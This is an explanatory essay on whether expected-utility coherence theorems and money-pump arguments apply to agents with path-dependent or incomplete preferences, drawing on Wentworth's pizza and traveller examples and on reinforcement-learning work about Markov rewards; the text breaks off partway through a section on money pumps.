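# Path-dependent preferences and the coherence theorems: do expected-utility arguments apply to agents whose preferences depend on history?

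## What are coherence theorems, and what makes a preference path-dependent?

A preference is path-dependent when it changes with how an agent reached a choice, or with what the agent already has. A coherence theorem is a claimed mathematical result that any agent whose choices don't amount to maximizing the expected value of some utility function is liable to follow a plan that leaves it worse off than it had to be. The two ideas conflict in an example from *Why Subagents?* (2019), a post on the forum LessWrong by the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth. He imagines an agent that prefers pepperoni pizza to mushroom when it has pepperoni, and mushroom to pepperoni when it has mushroom, so it never swaps one for the other.

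Wentworth originally thought nothing was wrong with this agent. Nobody can lead it through a cycle of losing trades, because it won't make the first trade, yet no scoring of pizza toppings reproduces its behaviour. If he was right on both points, an agent can be safe from exploitation without having a utility function. Much reasoning about rational agents, including advanced AI, has treated the two as the same thing. Wentworth later retracted his view that nothing was wrong with the agent in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), written with David Lorell. Explaining what is at stake in the pizza case requires some vocabulary from decision theory.

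### Preferences, gaps and utility functions

Decision theorists usually start from weak preference. In the notation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), A ≼ B means that the agent finds B at least as preferable as A. The other relations come out of this one:

- Strict preference, A ≺ B: the agent weakly prefers B to A, and does not weakly prefer A to B.
- Indifference, A ~ B: A ≼ B and B ≼ A both hold, so the agent finds the two equally good.
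- A preferential gap: neither A ≼ B nor B ≼ A holds.

A gap is easy to mistake for indifference, since in both cases the agent strictly prefers neither option. We can tell them apart by improving one option slightly, which Johan Gustafsson calls a sweetening in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022). Suppose the agent is indifferent between A and B, and let A⁺ be A with a penny added. The agent strictly prefers A⁺ to A, so if its preferences are transitive, it also strictly prefers A⁺ to B. If there is a gap between A and B instead, the agent may still strictly prefer neither A⁺ nor B. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of comparing two more people in the world who can read with two more people who live to sixty. Someone who can't rank those may still be unable to when the number of new readers goes up to three.

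Wentworth treats the pizza agent as having a gap in its preferences. His full menu has four items: plain cheese, pepperoni, mushroom, and a pizza with both toppings. The agent prefers anything to plain cheese, and prefers both toppings to either one alone. It has no preference between pepperoni and mushroom, which he interprets as a policy of keeping whichever it already has. He distinguishes this from indifference, since an indifferent agent would be willing to switch back and forth as long as switching was free.

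A utility function assigns a number to each option so that u(A) ≤ u(B) if and only if A ≼ B. For a finite set of options, such a function exists if and only if the preferences are complete (no gaps) and transitive (if A ≼ B and B ≼ C, then A ≼ C). So the pizza agent can't have a utility function over toppings. If pepperoni had the higher number, the agent would trade mushroom for it, but it refuses. If mushroom had the higher number, the agent would trade pepperoni for it, and it refuses that too. If the numbers were equal, the agent would be indifferent between the toppings and should trade mushroom for pepperoni plus a penny, but it also refuses that trade.

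One can, however, assign numbers that respect every preference the agent does have. For example, cheese can be 0, pepperoni 1, mushroom 2, and both toppings 3, or the values for pepperoni and mushroom can be swapped. Wentworth calls this a weak utility function. He objects that each version ranks pepperoni against mushroom when the agent has no such preference, as though the preference existed and we just didn't know which way it went.

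Whether a gap in an agent's preferences is a defect depends partly on what we take a preference to be. If preferences are just dispositions to choose, as on the "revealed preference" view popular among economists, then they are automatically complete, because an agent offered two pizzas must do something. Most philosophers take preferences to be judgments that explain choices, and many of them, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, deny that rationality requires completeness. A weaker and more common requirement is that it be possible to fill the gaps without breaking any other rule. The pizza agent meets this requirement, since its gap can be filled in either direction.

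A commenter on *Why Subagents?* asked what the agent picks when it holds neither pizza. Wentworth replied that the preferences don't specify this. The choice depends on the agent's internal structure, which a description in terms of preferences leaves out. That reply seems fair, but it means the list of preferences doesn't fully describe how the agent will behave.

### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

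So far the numbers only record an order. Expected utility also requires the relative differences between them to be meaningful, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern (1944) used lotteries to achieve this. A lottery is an option that yields various outcomes with stated probabilities; {pA, (1−p)B} yields A with probability p and B otherwise. Suppose someone prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. We offer them a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam and vary the odds until they find it exactly as good as Bangkok for certain. If that happens at a 3/4 chance of Cardiff, then Bangkok gets 3/4 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1. A scale from 1 to 5 would put Bangkok at 4 and represent the same preferences.

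The expected utility of a lottery is the sum of the utilities of its outcomes, each multiplied by its probability: EU(L) = Σ pₖ·u(Oₖ). Von Neumann and Morgenstern identified four conditions under which an agent's preferences match a ranking of lotteries by expected utility.

- Completeness: for any A and B, A ≼ B or B ≼ A. The agent can compare everything with everything.
- Transitivity: if A ≼ B and B ≼ C, then A ≼ C.
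- Continuity: if A ≼ B ≼ C, there is some probability p at which {pA, (1−p)C} ~ B. No outcome is so bad that a small enough chance of it can't be outweighed.
- Independence: for any C and any p above zero, A ≼ B if and only if {pA, (1−p)C} ≼ {pB, (1−p)C}. Mixing the same third thing into both options, in the same proportion, leaves their order alone.

Crossing a road to pick up a $10 bill means accepting a small risk of death for $10. Some people who doubt Continuity when A is death and the prize is $10 change their minds when they recall that they would do this. The economist Maurice Allais gave a counterexample to Independence that is harder to dismiss. Many people take $2,400 for certain over a gamble with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. The same people will often take a 33% chance of $2,500 over a 34% chance of $2,400. The second problem differs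 from the first only in replacing a 66% chance of $2,400, common to both options, with a 66% chance of nothing. Under Independence, this change shouldn't affect which option people prefer.

The theorem is that an agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that the agent always weakly prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit.

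This is a representation theorem. It shows that an agent's preferences obey these rules exactly when the agent ranks lotteries by this sum. The theorem does not involve trades, losses, exploiters or time. If an agent violates an axiom, the theorem implies only that no such function represents its preferences, and leaves open whether the agent will suffer for the violation.

The theorem also doesn't describe how the agent thinks. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky gives the example of a hospital administrator who wants to save as many lives as his budget allows. If he succeeds, one can describe his spending as putting a consistent price on a life, even though he may find the idea of such a price taboo and simply adjust his choices until he can't see how to save anyone else.

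### Money pumps and dominated strategies

The idea that incoherence leaves agents worse off comes from a different sort of argument. Gustafsson opens with a dean in 1955 and a job candidate who holds contract A, a full professorship at $5,000. Contract B is an associate professorship at $5,500, and contract C is an assistant professorship at $6,000. The candidate prefers A to B because A has more prestige and the difference in pay is small. He prefers B to C for the same reason. But he prefers C to A because the $1,000 difference in pay matters more to him than the prestige, so his preferences form a cycle.

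The dean charges the candidate $20 to swap A for C, another $20 to swap C for B, and another $20 to swap B for A. The candidate made each trade willingly, but he now holds the contract he started with and is $60 poorer, and the dean can offer him the same trades again.

In a money pump like this one, the agent's preferences permit each trade, but the series leaves the agent with something worse than it could have kept. The candidate has followed a dominated strategy, meaning that he strictly prefers the result of another plan that was open to him (here, staying in his chair). A strategy can be dominated even if we don't know how the agent values one good against another. In an example of Yudkowsky's, Alice begins with 8 apples and 1 orange, trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then an orange for 2 apples, then an orange for 3 apples. She ends with 5 apples and 1 orange, so she has lost three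 apples and gained nothing, however she values oranges against apples.

The dean's routine is a weak argument because a candidate who saw it coming could stop it. He would know that he'd buy A back at the third step, so accepting the second trade would leave him with A minus some money, which he likes less than C. He would therefore take C and refuse the second trade. Gustafsson sets a stricter standard. A money-pump argument has to show that an otherwise rational agent who breaks the rule would, in some possible situation, pay for something it could have kept for free, *even though it knew in advance what decision problem it was facing*. He then builds a pump that meets this standard. In a version using the dean's contracts, the dean tells the candidate that he can pay $20 now and have A. If the candidate refuses, the dean will offer him B instead of A, and if he refuses that, C instead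 of A.

The candidate reasons backwards from the last offer, where he would take C over A. The middle offer is therefore really a choice between B and C, and he would take B. That makes the first offer really a choice between A less $20 and B, and since he prefers A to B by more than $20, he pays. Had he turned down all three offers, he would have kept A without paying. This reasoning assumes that at each point he considers only what can still happen. Defenders of path-dependent agents have good reason to examine that assumption.

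Gustafsson offers money-pump arguments for three of the four axioms, including Completeness, and what he describes as almost a money-pump argument for the fourth, Continuity. The pizza agent violates Completeness, so if Gustafsson's argument for that axiom succeeds, the agent is vulnerable to a money pump after all.

Writers on AI often don't distinguish representation theorems from money-pump arguments. Yudkowsky describes a large family of coherence theorems that all point to the same core properties: an agent that avoids some particular kind of self-defeating behavior can be viewed as having some particular kind of consistency. Critics deny that any theorem in the family shows that avoiding dominated strategies requires an agent to maximize expected utility. The inference from theorems or money pumps to the prediction that capable agents will be expected-utility maximizers is best called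 a coherence argument, to distinguish it from the mathematics.

"Not exploitable" also covers two different standards. An agent is unexploitable if its own preferences never compel it to accept a sure loss. An unexploitable agent is opportunistic if it also never passes up a sure gain. A case from the commenter under *Why Subagents?* separates the two, perhaps unintentionally. Suppose someone offers the pizza agent a penny to swap its mushroom pizza for pepperoni, and then another penny to swap back. The agent refuses both offers. It has lost nothing, so it is unexploitable in this case, but it could have had the same mushroom pizza and two cents. If it knew that both offers were coming, refusing them was a dominated strategy by the definition just given, because the agent surely prefers mushroom and two cents to mushroom alone. Wentworth originally made the careful claim that the agent is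 "not *necessarily* executing a dominated strategy", which is true but leaves open how often such offers turn up.

### Three ways a preference can depend on the past

The phrase "path-dependent" covers at least three things, and arguments that work for one may fail for another.

In the pizza case the agent favours whichever pizza it currently holds, regardless of how it got that pizza or what it held last week. The agent can be described as having two opposite strict preferences, one for each holding, or as having a single gap in its preferences and a habit of keeping what it has when it meets a gap. Wentworth begins with the first description and moves to the second. The choice matters for the axioms because an agent whose strict preference flips with its holding has no single ranking of toppings for them to apply to, while an agent with a gap has one incomplete ranking.

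Other agents value the history itself. Someone who has promised a neighbour first refusal on a bicycle may prefer selling it to the neighbour over selling it to a stranger at the same price, but would prefer the reverse if the promise had gone to the stranger. Similarly, a parent with one concert ticket and two children might toss a coin, then prefer that the elder child go after heads and the younger after tails. The parent has a stable preference for respecting a fair toss, but to an observer who records only who gets the ticket, the parent's preference will seem to flip for no reason.

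The natural fix for this kind of agent is to describe the outcomes more fully, as "the elder child goes, having won the toss" and "the elder child goes, having lost it". Gustafsson defines a final outcome as a description of the world that captures everything the agent cares about, so the toss belongs in the outcome. The parent may then have a complete and transitive ranking. Gustafsson also considers an agent with cyclic preferences, which could claim to dislike having paid for A when it could have kept A for free, and so escape the money pump by redescribing its outcomes. If there is no limit on such descriptions, it becomes hard to show that any agent's preferences are irrational.

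Other agents have path-dependent preferences because their route changed their internal state, which now affects their choices. Wentworth's example is a traveller who prefers New York to Boston after coming from Washington, but Boston to New York after coming from Philadelphia. The traveller needn't care about having been in Washington, or even remember it.

The visible state is what an observer records, in this case just "New York". The full state also includes whatever inside the agent carries the effect of its past. Wentworth splits any visible state in two whenever later preferences depend on how the agent got there, and keeps splitting until the preferences between full states no longer depend on the route. "New York (from Washington)" and "New York (from Philadelphia)" become different states that look the same from outside. The traveller cannot move directly from one to the other and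 so, Wentworth argues, can have no preference between them. This again leaves a gap in the traveller's preferences, which is why Wentworth treats path dependence and incomplete preferences as one problem.

The recipe also shows that some apparent cycles aren't cycles. When a commenter on the post asked about an agent that goes round a losing cycle once, notices, and stops, Wentworth answered that it never truly cycled. The agent's observable state returns to its starting point, he said, but its full state doesn't, because the part that detects cycles has changed. His favourite real example is a financial market. Trading moves wealth among the participants, so a market that returns to the same prices may hold a different portfolio the second time, depending on who got rich in between.

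The promise-keeper cares about the past itself, while the traveller's past is only a cause of what they now want. A rough test shows the difference. If the promise-keeper forgets the promise and sells the bicycle to the stranger, they have still done something worse by their own standards. But if the traveller's inner state is reset to that of someone who came off the Philadelphia train, choosing Boston is not a mistake.

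### The thesis

According to a later review comment under *Why Subagents?*, the post would imply that the coherence theorems that lead to expected utility are too strong, because path-dependent preferences are not necessarily incoherent in practice. The correct selection theorems for the agents that optimization processes actually produce would therefore involve some notion weaker than expected-utility maximization. A selection theorem describes the structure an agent must have if a given process, such as evolution, market competition or the training of a neural network, produced it in a given range of environments.

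The first part depends on what "incoherent" means. In *Why Subagents?*, preferences are consistent as long as they contain no cycles, and by that standard the pizza agent is coherent almost by definition. If a coherent agent must also be opportunistic, then forgoing the two cents counts against the agent.

The second part needs a separate premise about what selection penalizes and rewards. Wentworth's premise was that selection pressure usually doesn't act on path dependence itself. A market ruins firms that waste money, regardless of what they would have chosen had they reached their current position by a different route. This is plausible for waste. But competition and training also reward gains, and in an environment that keeps offering pennies for swaps, an agent that accepts them will slowly pull ahead of one that keeps its mushroom pizza. So the first part could be true and the second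 false if such offers are common enough where agents are selected. The review comment also doesn't specify the weaker notion meant to replace expected utility.

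## Do path-dependent preferences break the expected-utility axioms?

Whether path-dependent preferences break the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms depends on what we count as an outcome. If the outcomes are just "New York" and "Boston", Wentworth's traveller has no consistent ranking of them. If the outcomes are whole journeys, the traveller can satisfy all four axioms, but then some utility function fits any behaviour at all. Path dependence does break a fifth axiom, which reinforcement learning researchers add to score behaviour one step at a time.

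### Splitting New York

Strictly speaking, the traveller hasn't broken an axiom yet. The axioms apply to a single preference relation, and the traveller has one for arrivals from Washington and the opposite one for arrivals from Philadelphia.

Wentworth's recipe in *Why Subagents?* merges them into one by splitting the visible states. New York splits, and so does Boston, though Wentworth mentions only the two New Yorks. We now have four full states and two preferences:

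- New York (from Washington) over Boston (from Washington).
- Boston (from Philadelphia) over New York (from Philadelphia).

The route is now part of each state's name, so neither preference can change with it, and we can stop splitting.

Boston has to be split too. If we left it whole, the traveller would prefer New York (from Washington) to Boston, and Boston to New York (from Philadelphia). By transitivity, they would then prefer one New York to the other, which would contradict Wentworth's next claim, that the agent "does not, and cannot, have a preference between these two nodes". Splitting Boston leaves two separate pairs of states, and nothing so far ranks a state in one pair against a state in the other.

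### Preferring what you can't swap

Wentworth says "cannot" because there is no way to get directly from one New York to the other. This doesn't seem to be enough, since people have preferences among many things they can't swap, such as the towns they might have grown up in. A traveller who reached New York after a miserable stop in Philadelphia can think it would have been better to arrive from Washington.

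The traveller may also face the choice earlier, while still at home and picking a route. They are then choosing between two full states, neither of which can later be reached from the other. And the Completeness axiom covers every pair of lotteries over the outcomes, whether or not anyone ever offers them.

Whether Wentworth's step holds depends on what preferences are. If they are dispositions to choose, and the traveller never faces a choice that bears on the two New Yorks, then he has no preference between them. If they are judgments, we can't infer from the lack of a trade whether he has one. Wentworth's other example, a financial market, is harder to dismiss. He says a market can't prefer one distribution of wealth among its traders to another, since they will never spontaneously redistribute it. That sounds right, but I think it's because a market, unlike a traveller, makes no judgments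 beyond its members' trades.

So splitting doesn't settle whether the traveller has a preference between the routes. A path-dependent agent can have incomplete preferences, but path dependence doesn't require them.

### Whole journeys as outcomes

Suppose the traveller does fill them in. The journey through Washington to New York has a utility of 3, Washington to Boston 2, Philadelphia to Boston 1, and Philadelphia to New York 0. The traveller ranks every lottery over the four journeys by its expected utility. By the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, these preferences satisfy all four axioms, yet they are still path-dependent to someone who records only the destinations.

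The same thing works in general. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, study reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. They define a history as a sequence of observations and actions, o₁, a₁, o₂, a₂ and so on, and take finite histories as the outcomes. If an agent's preferences over probability distributions on histories satisfy the four axioms, there is a utility function u over histories. We can even turn it into rewards. The reward for taking step t after history h is the change in utility that the step brings:

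r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h)

Here h·t is the history h with t added at the end. These rewards add up along a history to the utility of the whole history, apart from a constant.

Each reward depends on everything that came before it. Bowling and colleagues point out that an agent with limited memory may not be able to compute such a reward. An agent that makes twenty two-way choices has 1,048,576 possible histories, and each can have a utility unrelated to the others.

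We can't simply rule out histories as outcomes, because many ordinary goals are about them. The blog post *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) gives the example of wanting to write a book that at least one person reads every year for the next thousand years. There may be no snapshot of the world from which we could tell whether the writer succeeded, since records can disappear or be false. The post distinguishes utility functions over snapshots from those over the entire course of the world, and argues that no coherence theorem requires us to use the first kind. Its author later lost confidence in the exact definitions but stood by the broad argument.

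Adding history to the description of an outcome can't account for one kind of path dependence. Suppose the traveller, while still at home, prefers going through Philadelphia to New York over going through Philadelphia to Boston. After the stop in Philadelphia, they choose Boston anyway. The traveller has ranked the same two complete journeys in opposite ways at different times. The descriptions already include all of the history, so no single function over journeys can represent both rankings. The four axioms allow this because they constrain an agent's preferences at one time and don't require the agent to keep them.

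### A utility function for everything

If any history can have any utility, it is very easy to find a utility function that an agent maximizes. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, used this in 2018 against the argument that coherent AI systems must pursue goals. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* illustrates his point with a creature that just twitches on the ground. The creature perfectly maximizes a utility function that returns 1 if the creature does what it in fact does, given the entire history of the world so far, and 0 otherwise. The LessWrong reply *comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed* observes that every other object in the universe also maximizes a function of this kind.

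Under the same function, the behaviour that money pumps were meant to expose counts as coherent. *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* considers someone who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley, and $50 to return to San Francisco. If the outcomes are cities, this person has paid $150 to end up where they started, but if the outcomes are whole trajectories, they may value the round trip itself.

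Going back to snapshots doesn't solve the problem if the snapshots are detailed enough. The person who returns to San Francisco is older and remembers the trip. They have never been in exactly that state before, so their choices don't form a cycle over states either.

This shows that a record of behaviour can't count against the claim that an agent maximizes some utility function over histories, but not that all preferences over histories satisfy the axioms. Someone who prefers the first of three journeys to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first breaks Transitivity, however detailed our descriptions of the journeys are. Someone who can't compare two of them breaks Completeness. The axioms still have content if we have a fixed list of outcomes and some way of finding out how the agent ranks them, but they rule out nothing if we can only watch the agent and may redescribe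 the outcomes after each choice.

### Which differences may count?

The philosopher John Broome accepts redescription in general but has tried to limit it. Suppose someone compares cars A and B by speed, B and C by safety, and A and C by beauty, and their preferences end up violating Transitivity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Broome would argue that the desirability of a fully specified option shouldn't depend on what we compare it to. If the comparison changes how the person sees the car, the car's description should include that change; otherwise, the comparison changes nothing.

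On its own, this would let anyone escape any cycle. Broome therefore adds what he calls rational requirements of indifference. Some differences between outcomes don't justify a preference, and a rational agent has to be indifferent between outcomes that differ only in those ways. We may split an outcome in two only if the difference could give someone a reason to prefer one to the other.

This gives different results for different path-dependent agents. A person who promised a neighbour first refusal on a bicycle has a good reason to care about the promise, so "sold to the stranger" and "sold to the stranger after promising the neighbour" are different outcomes. Having come from Washington isn't obviously a reason for the traveller to prefer New York to Boston. Unless the traveller has some further reason (perhaps they saw enough old buildings in Philadelphia and don't want to see more in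 Boston), New York is the same outcome by either route, and their preferences contradict each other. I'm unsure what to say about the pizza agent. "I already had it" might be a reason to keep a pizza, but it's a weak one when someone offers money for the swap.

The main objection is that we can no longer apply the axioms without deciding what is worth caring about. Part of the appeal of expected utility theory was that it only required an agent's preferences to be consistent with one another. Anyone who agrees with David Hume that reason doesn't tell us what to want will deny that there are any requirements of indifference.

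*Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* gives a practical version of this objection. If you refuse an ice cream and then accept the same offer a second later, you end up in a slightly different state from the one you refused, because you also remember refusing. People will still think your preferences are incoherent, because this difference doesn't matter to us and we ignore it. But no coherence theorem rules out an agent that cares about it enormously, or one that cares about the exact pattern of static on a television.

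Broome could reply that we are judging whether agents are rational, and that an agent who cares about television static for its own sake is irrational. That may be a fair answer when we are assessing a person, but it helps less in predicting what an unfamiliar agent will do, because we would have to know in advance which differences the agent cares about.

### The axiom that path dependence does break

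Reinforcement learning researchers avoid this dispute by restricting the form of the utility function. They start from Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, which says that we can think of any goal as maximizing the expected sum of a single numerical reward. They usually also want the reward to be Markov, meaning that it depends only on the latest step, not on earlier history.

*Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) examines what this assumes about preferences. In its example, an agent starts in state s₀ and passes through either s₁ or ŝ₁. Both routes lead to s₂, from which the agent can go to s₃ or ŝ₃. The four standard axioms allow the agent to prefer s₃ if it came through s₁ and ŝ₃ if it came through ŝ₁, which is the traveller's pattern. At s₂, such an agent has to remember which route it took to know which state it prefers.

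They add an axiom to exclude such preferences. A trajectory is a sequence of steps, and τ·L is the trajectory τ followed by the lottery L. Like most of this literature, they write A ≽ B when the agent weakly prefers A to B, so the better option is now on the left.

- Memorylessness: for every state s, every trajectory τ that ends in s, and all lotteries L and M that start from s, τ·L ≽ τ·M if and only if L ≽ M.

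The condition is that deleting a past shared by two futures doesn't change which future the agent prefers. The agent's preferences satisfy this condition and the four standard axioms if and only if some function of the form u(t·τ) = r(t) + m(t)u(τ) represents them. Each step t has a reward r(t) and a positive multiplier m(t) on the utility of everything that follows, so we can calculate a trajectory's utility from two numbers per step instead of assigning a separate number to each trajectory.

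Under Memorylessness, an early step can still make everything after it more or less important, but it can't reverse a preference. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh also state two stronger conditions. Additivity fixes all the multipliers at 1. Path-obliviousness makes any two trajectories with the same start and end equally good. This condition suits chess, where only the final position counts, but not figure skating.

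| Condition added to the four axioms | What the past can do | Utility of a history |
|---|---|---|
| None | Reverse any later preference | Any u(h) |
| Memorylessness | Change how much the future matters | r(t) + m(t)u(τ) |
| Additivity | Add or subtract a fixed amount | r(t) + u(τ) |
| Path-obliviousness | Nothing, apart from fixing the start and end states | φ(s′) − φ(s), for start s and end s′ |

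Bowling and colleagues state a different fifth axiom for histories of observations and actions. It uses a discount γ(t) between 0 and 1 for each step t.

- Temporal γ-Indifference: for all distributions over histories A and B, and every step t,

1/(γ(t)+1) (t·A) + γ(t)/(γ(t)+1) B ~ 1/(γ(t)+1) (t·B) + γ(t)/(γ(t)+1) A

If γ(t) = 1, the condition requires the agent to be indifferent between two fair coin tosses. The first gives either A preceded by step t, or B alone. The second gives either B preceded by step t, or A alone. The agent therefore can't care which of the two histories the extra step delays.

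For other values of γ(t), we can apply the utility function u to both sides and multiply out the fractions:

u(t·A) + γ(t)u(B) = u(t·B) + γ(t)u(A)

Rearranging gives u(t·A) − γ(t)u(A) = u(t·B) − γ(t)u(B). The quantity on the left is therefore the same whichever future we put in for A, and we can call it r(t). This gives the form in their main theorem:

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

According to the theorem, preferences over distributions of histories satisfy all five axioms if and only if a utility function of this form represents them, with the utility of the empty history set to 0.

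The traveller's preferences can't satisfy the equation, which implies that u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t)(u(A) − u(B)). Let A be New York and B Boston. If t is the stop in Washington, the left side is positive, so u(A) must be greater than u(B). If t is the stop in Philadelphia, the left side is negative, so u(A) must be less than u(B). No choice of discounts can remove this contradiction, since none of them is negative.

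Bowling and colleagues also prove that, if γ(t) can be any non-negative number, their fifth axiom is equivalent to Memorylessness given the other four. Strictly, this seems to require γ(t) to be above zero. When γ(t) = 0, the agent stops caring what happens after t, even if it would otherwise have preferred A to B, and Memorylessness doesn't allow that. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) uses a version of Memorylessness that allows it. In this version, each event either leaves all preferences over what follows unchanged or is "terminal", meaning that it makes the agent indifferent between all continuations. So a past event may remove a preference, but it still can't reverse one.

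Dislike of risk can also produce path dependence. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that receives a first reward of 0 or 1 at random and then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. The agent wants a high average total but is penalized for variance. If both first rewards are equally likely, always choosing 1 gives an average total of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25, while choosing the opposite of the first reward always gives a total of 1. The second policy scores higher if the penalty is more than 2 per unit of variance, and it requires the agent to remember the first reward. They attribute this to a violation of the fifth axiom. But ranking lotteries by average minus a variance penalty also violates Independence, because the variance of a mixture is not generally the average of the variances of its parts. So an agent can have an understandable reason for path dependence and still violate one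 of the original four axioms.

### A task that no reward on single steps can express

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) study the same limit from a reward designer's perspective in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*. The designer has a task in mind, such as a set of acceptable policies, and looks for a Markov reward that gives every acceptable policy a higher value than every unacceptable one. Abel and colleagues prove that no such reward exists for some tasks.

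Their most useful example has two states and two actions, and the agent must take a different action in each state. It can take action 1 in the first state and action 2 in the second, or the reverse. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses a simple layout for this task, in which the agent alternates between the states whichever action it takes.

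We can check the result by hand in this layout. Let x₁ and x₂ be the total discounted rewards from always taking action 1 or action 2 in the first state, and y₁ and y₂ the same for the second state. The four policies then have these values:

- Acceptable: x₁ + y₂ and x₂ + y₁.
- Unacceptable: x₁ + y₁ and x₂ + y₂.

The values of the two acceptable policies add up to x₁ + x₂ + y₁ + y₂, and so do the values of the two unacceptable ones. If each acceptable policy were worth more than each unacceptable one, the acceptable pair would have the larger total. So no reward on single steps can rank both acceptable policies above both unacceptable ones.

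The traveller has the same problem. "Washington then New York" and "Philadelphia then Boston" are the good combinations, so whether the second choice is good depends on the first. Another of Abel and colleagues' examples is an agent on a grid that may walk in any direction as long as it always walks in the same one. If the state records only the agent's position, no Markov reward expresses this task.

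These cases aren't rare among randomly chosen tasks. Abel and colleagues sampled 200 sets of acceptable policies for each setting they tried, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no suitable reward, and the share with a suitable reward fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. People don't choose tasks at random, so we can't infer from this how often real designers would run into the problem. They can check a given task with the paper's efficient algorithm, which either constructs a suitable reward or reports that none exists.

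Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh note, however, that if the goal is a single policy that picks an action from the current state alone, we can give a reward of +1 whenever the agent follows it and −1 whenever it doesn't. This is Shah's trivial function applied to single steps. Such a reward stops working once the agent's choice in a given state depends on the route. Under a Markov reward, the best thing to do in New York is the same however the agent got there. If an agent maximizing such a reward stays after one route and leaves after the other, it must be indifferent between staying and leaving. We can test that by offering it a small bonus to do the opposite, which an indifferent agent would accept. Behaviour can therefore refute the claim that an agent maximizes a Markov reward over its *visible* states, though it couldn't refute the same claim about utility functions over histories.

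### Giving the reward a memory

The obvious repair is to put the missing part of the past into the state, as Wentworth does with New York. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh suggest the same for goals that depend on the past. The state often needs much less than the full history. In the two-state task, one bit of memory is enough to record the last action in the first state, and the reward can then be 1 if the action in the second state is different. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* confirms that reward machines, which keep a small running summary of the past and base rewards on it, can express this task. Linear temporal logic, a formal language for conditions such as "eventually reach A", can also express it.

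Another repair is to use several rewards at once. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows that for any set of deterministic policies, some set of Markov rewards characterizes it. In the two-state task, for example, one reward could count uses of action 1 and another uses of action 2, and a policy would be acceptable if both counts were above zero. Bowling and colleagues warn that using several rewards breaks at least one of their axioms.

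It depends on how we combine the rewards, though. Shakerinava and colleagues drop Continuity, so an agent can treat some outcome as so unsafe that no chance of it is worth taking. Its utilities are then lists of numbers, which it compares by their first entries, using later entries only to break ties. But they keep their version of Memorylessness, so the traveller is still just as much of a problem. Even an infinitely strong preference for safety isn't path-dependent in this sense.

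To allow for human preferences that violate the reward hypothesis, *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) scores each trajectory as a whole, without assuming that the score splits into rewards for single steps. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, treat Markov reward as one of many languages for goals and list several that can express more, including temporal logic and short programs that produce rewards.

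Adding history to the state does not remove an agent's preferential gaps. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a goal expressed as a Markov reward must satisfy all five axioms, so any two outcomes must be comparable. The same is true of rewards that depend on the whole history, since they come from a utility function that assigns every history a number. If the traveller ranks all four journeys, splitting New York and Boston into separate states according to where the traveller came from is enough to give them a reward function. But if they have no preference between arriving in New York from Washington and arriving from Philadelphia, and wouldn't acquire one if one of the trips got slightly cheaper, then no reward function represents their preferences exactly, however much history it includes.

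## Can an agent with path-dependent preferences be drained of money?

Whether a trader can drain a path-dependent agent of money depends on how the agent's preferences shift when its holdings change. An agent that grows attached to whatever it has is safe, while an agent that always wants what it lacks will keep paying for trades that return it to the goods it started with. Neither agent has a utility function over the goods themselves.

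### Why the pizza agent is safe

Wentworth thought the pizza agent was safe because its strict preferences contain no cycle. If it also trades only for things it strictly prefers, we can prove that it never returns to its starting point with less money.

The proof numbers the options so that every trade the agent accepts moves it to a higher number. For a finite list, we find an option that the agent doesn't strictly prefer to any other on the list, give it the lowest unused number, cross it off, and repeat with the rest. Such an option always exists. If it didn't, we could start anywhere and keep stepping to an option the agent likes less. Because the list is finite, we would eventually reach an option we had already visited, and the steps between the two visits would form a cycle.

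*Why Subagents?* uses this procedure, called topological sorting, to construct the weak utility function. If the agent strictly prefers B to A, we must cross off A before B, so B always gets the higher number.

To prove anything about money, we have to include money in the options. "Mushroom and $10" and "mushroom and $9" are then separate options, and we assume that the agent strictly prefers the first, so the first has the higher number. Since every trade the agent accepts moves it to an option with a higher number, no series of trades can take it from mushroom and $10 to mushroom and $9. It must eventually stop trading, because it can't visit the same option twice.

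The proof works with any such numbering. Each numbering ranks pepperoni against mushroom even though the agent doesn't, but this doesn't affect the proof because the agent never trades between them.

Without the condition that the agent trades only for things it strictly prefers, it can lose money. Suppose it is also willing to swap toppings when it prefers neither option. It might trade mushroom and $10 for pepperoni and $10, then trade that for mushroom and $9.99. Neither swap goes against a preference, but the agent has lost a penny. A commenter on *Why Not Subagents?* calls this a single-souring money pump and agrees that an agent can avoid it by trading only for what it strictly prefers, although such an agent may forgo gains.

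### Agents that also swap for free

Many agents will swap one thing for another if they are indifferent between them. Ruling out cycles of strict preference isn't enough to protect these agents from losing money. Suppose an agent strictly prefers A to B but is indifferent between B and C, and between C and A. With only one strict preference, it can't have a strict cycle. But if it holds A, it might swap A for C, swap C for B, and then pay to get A back.

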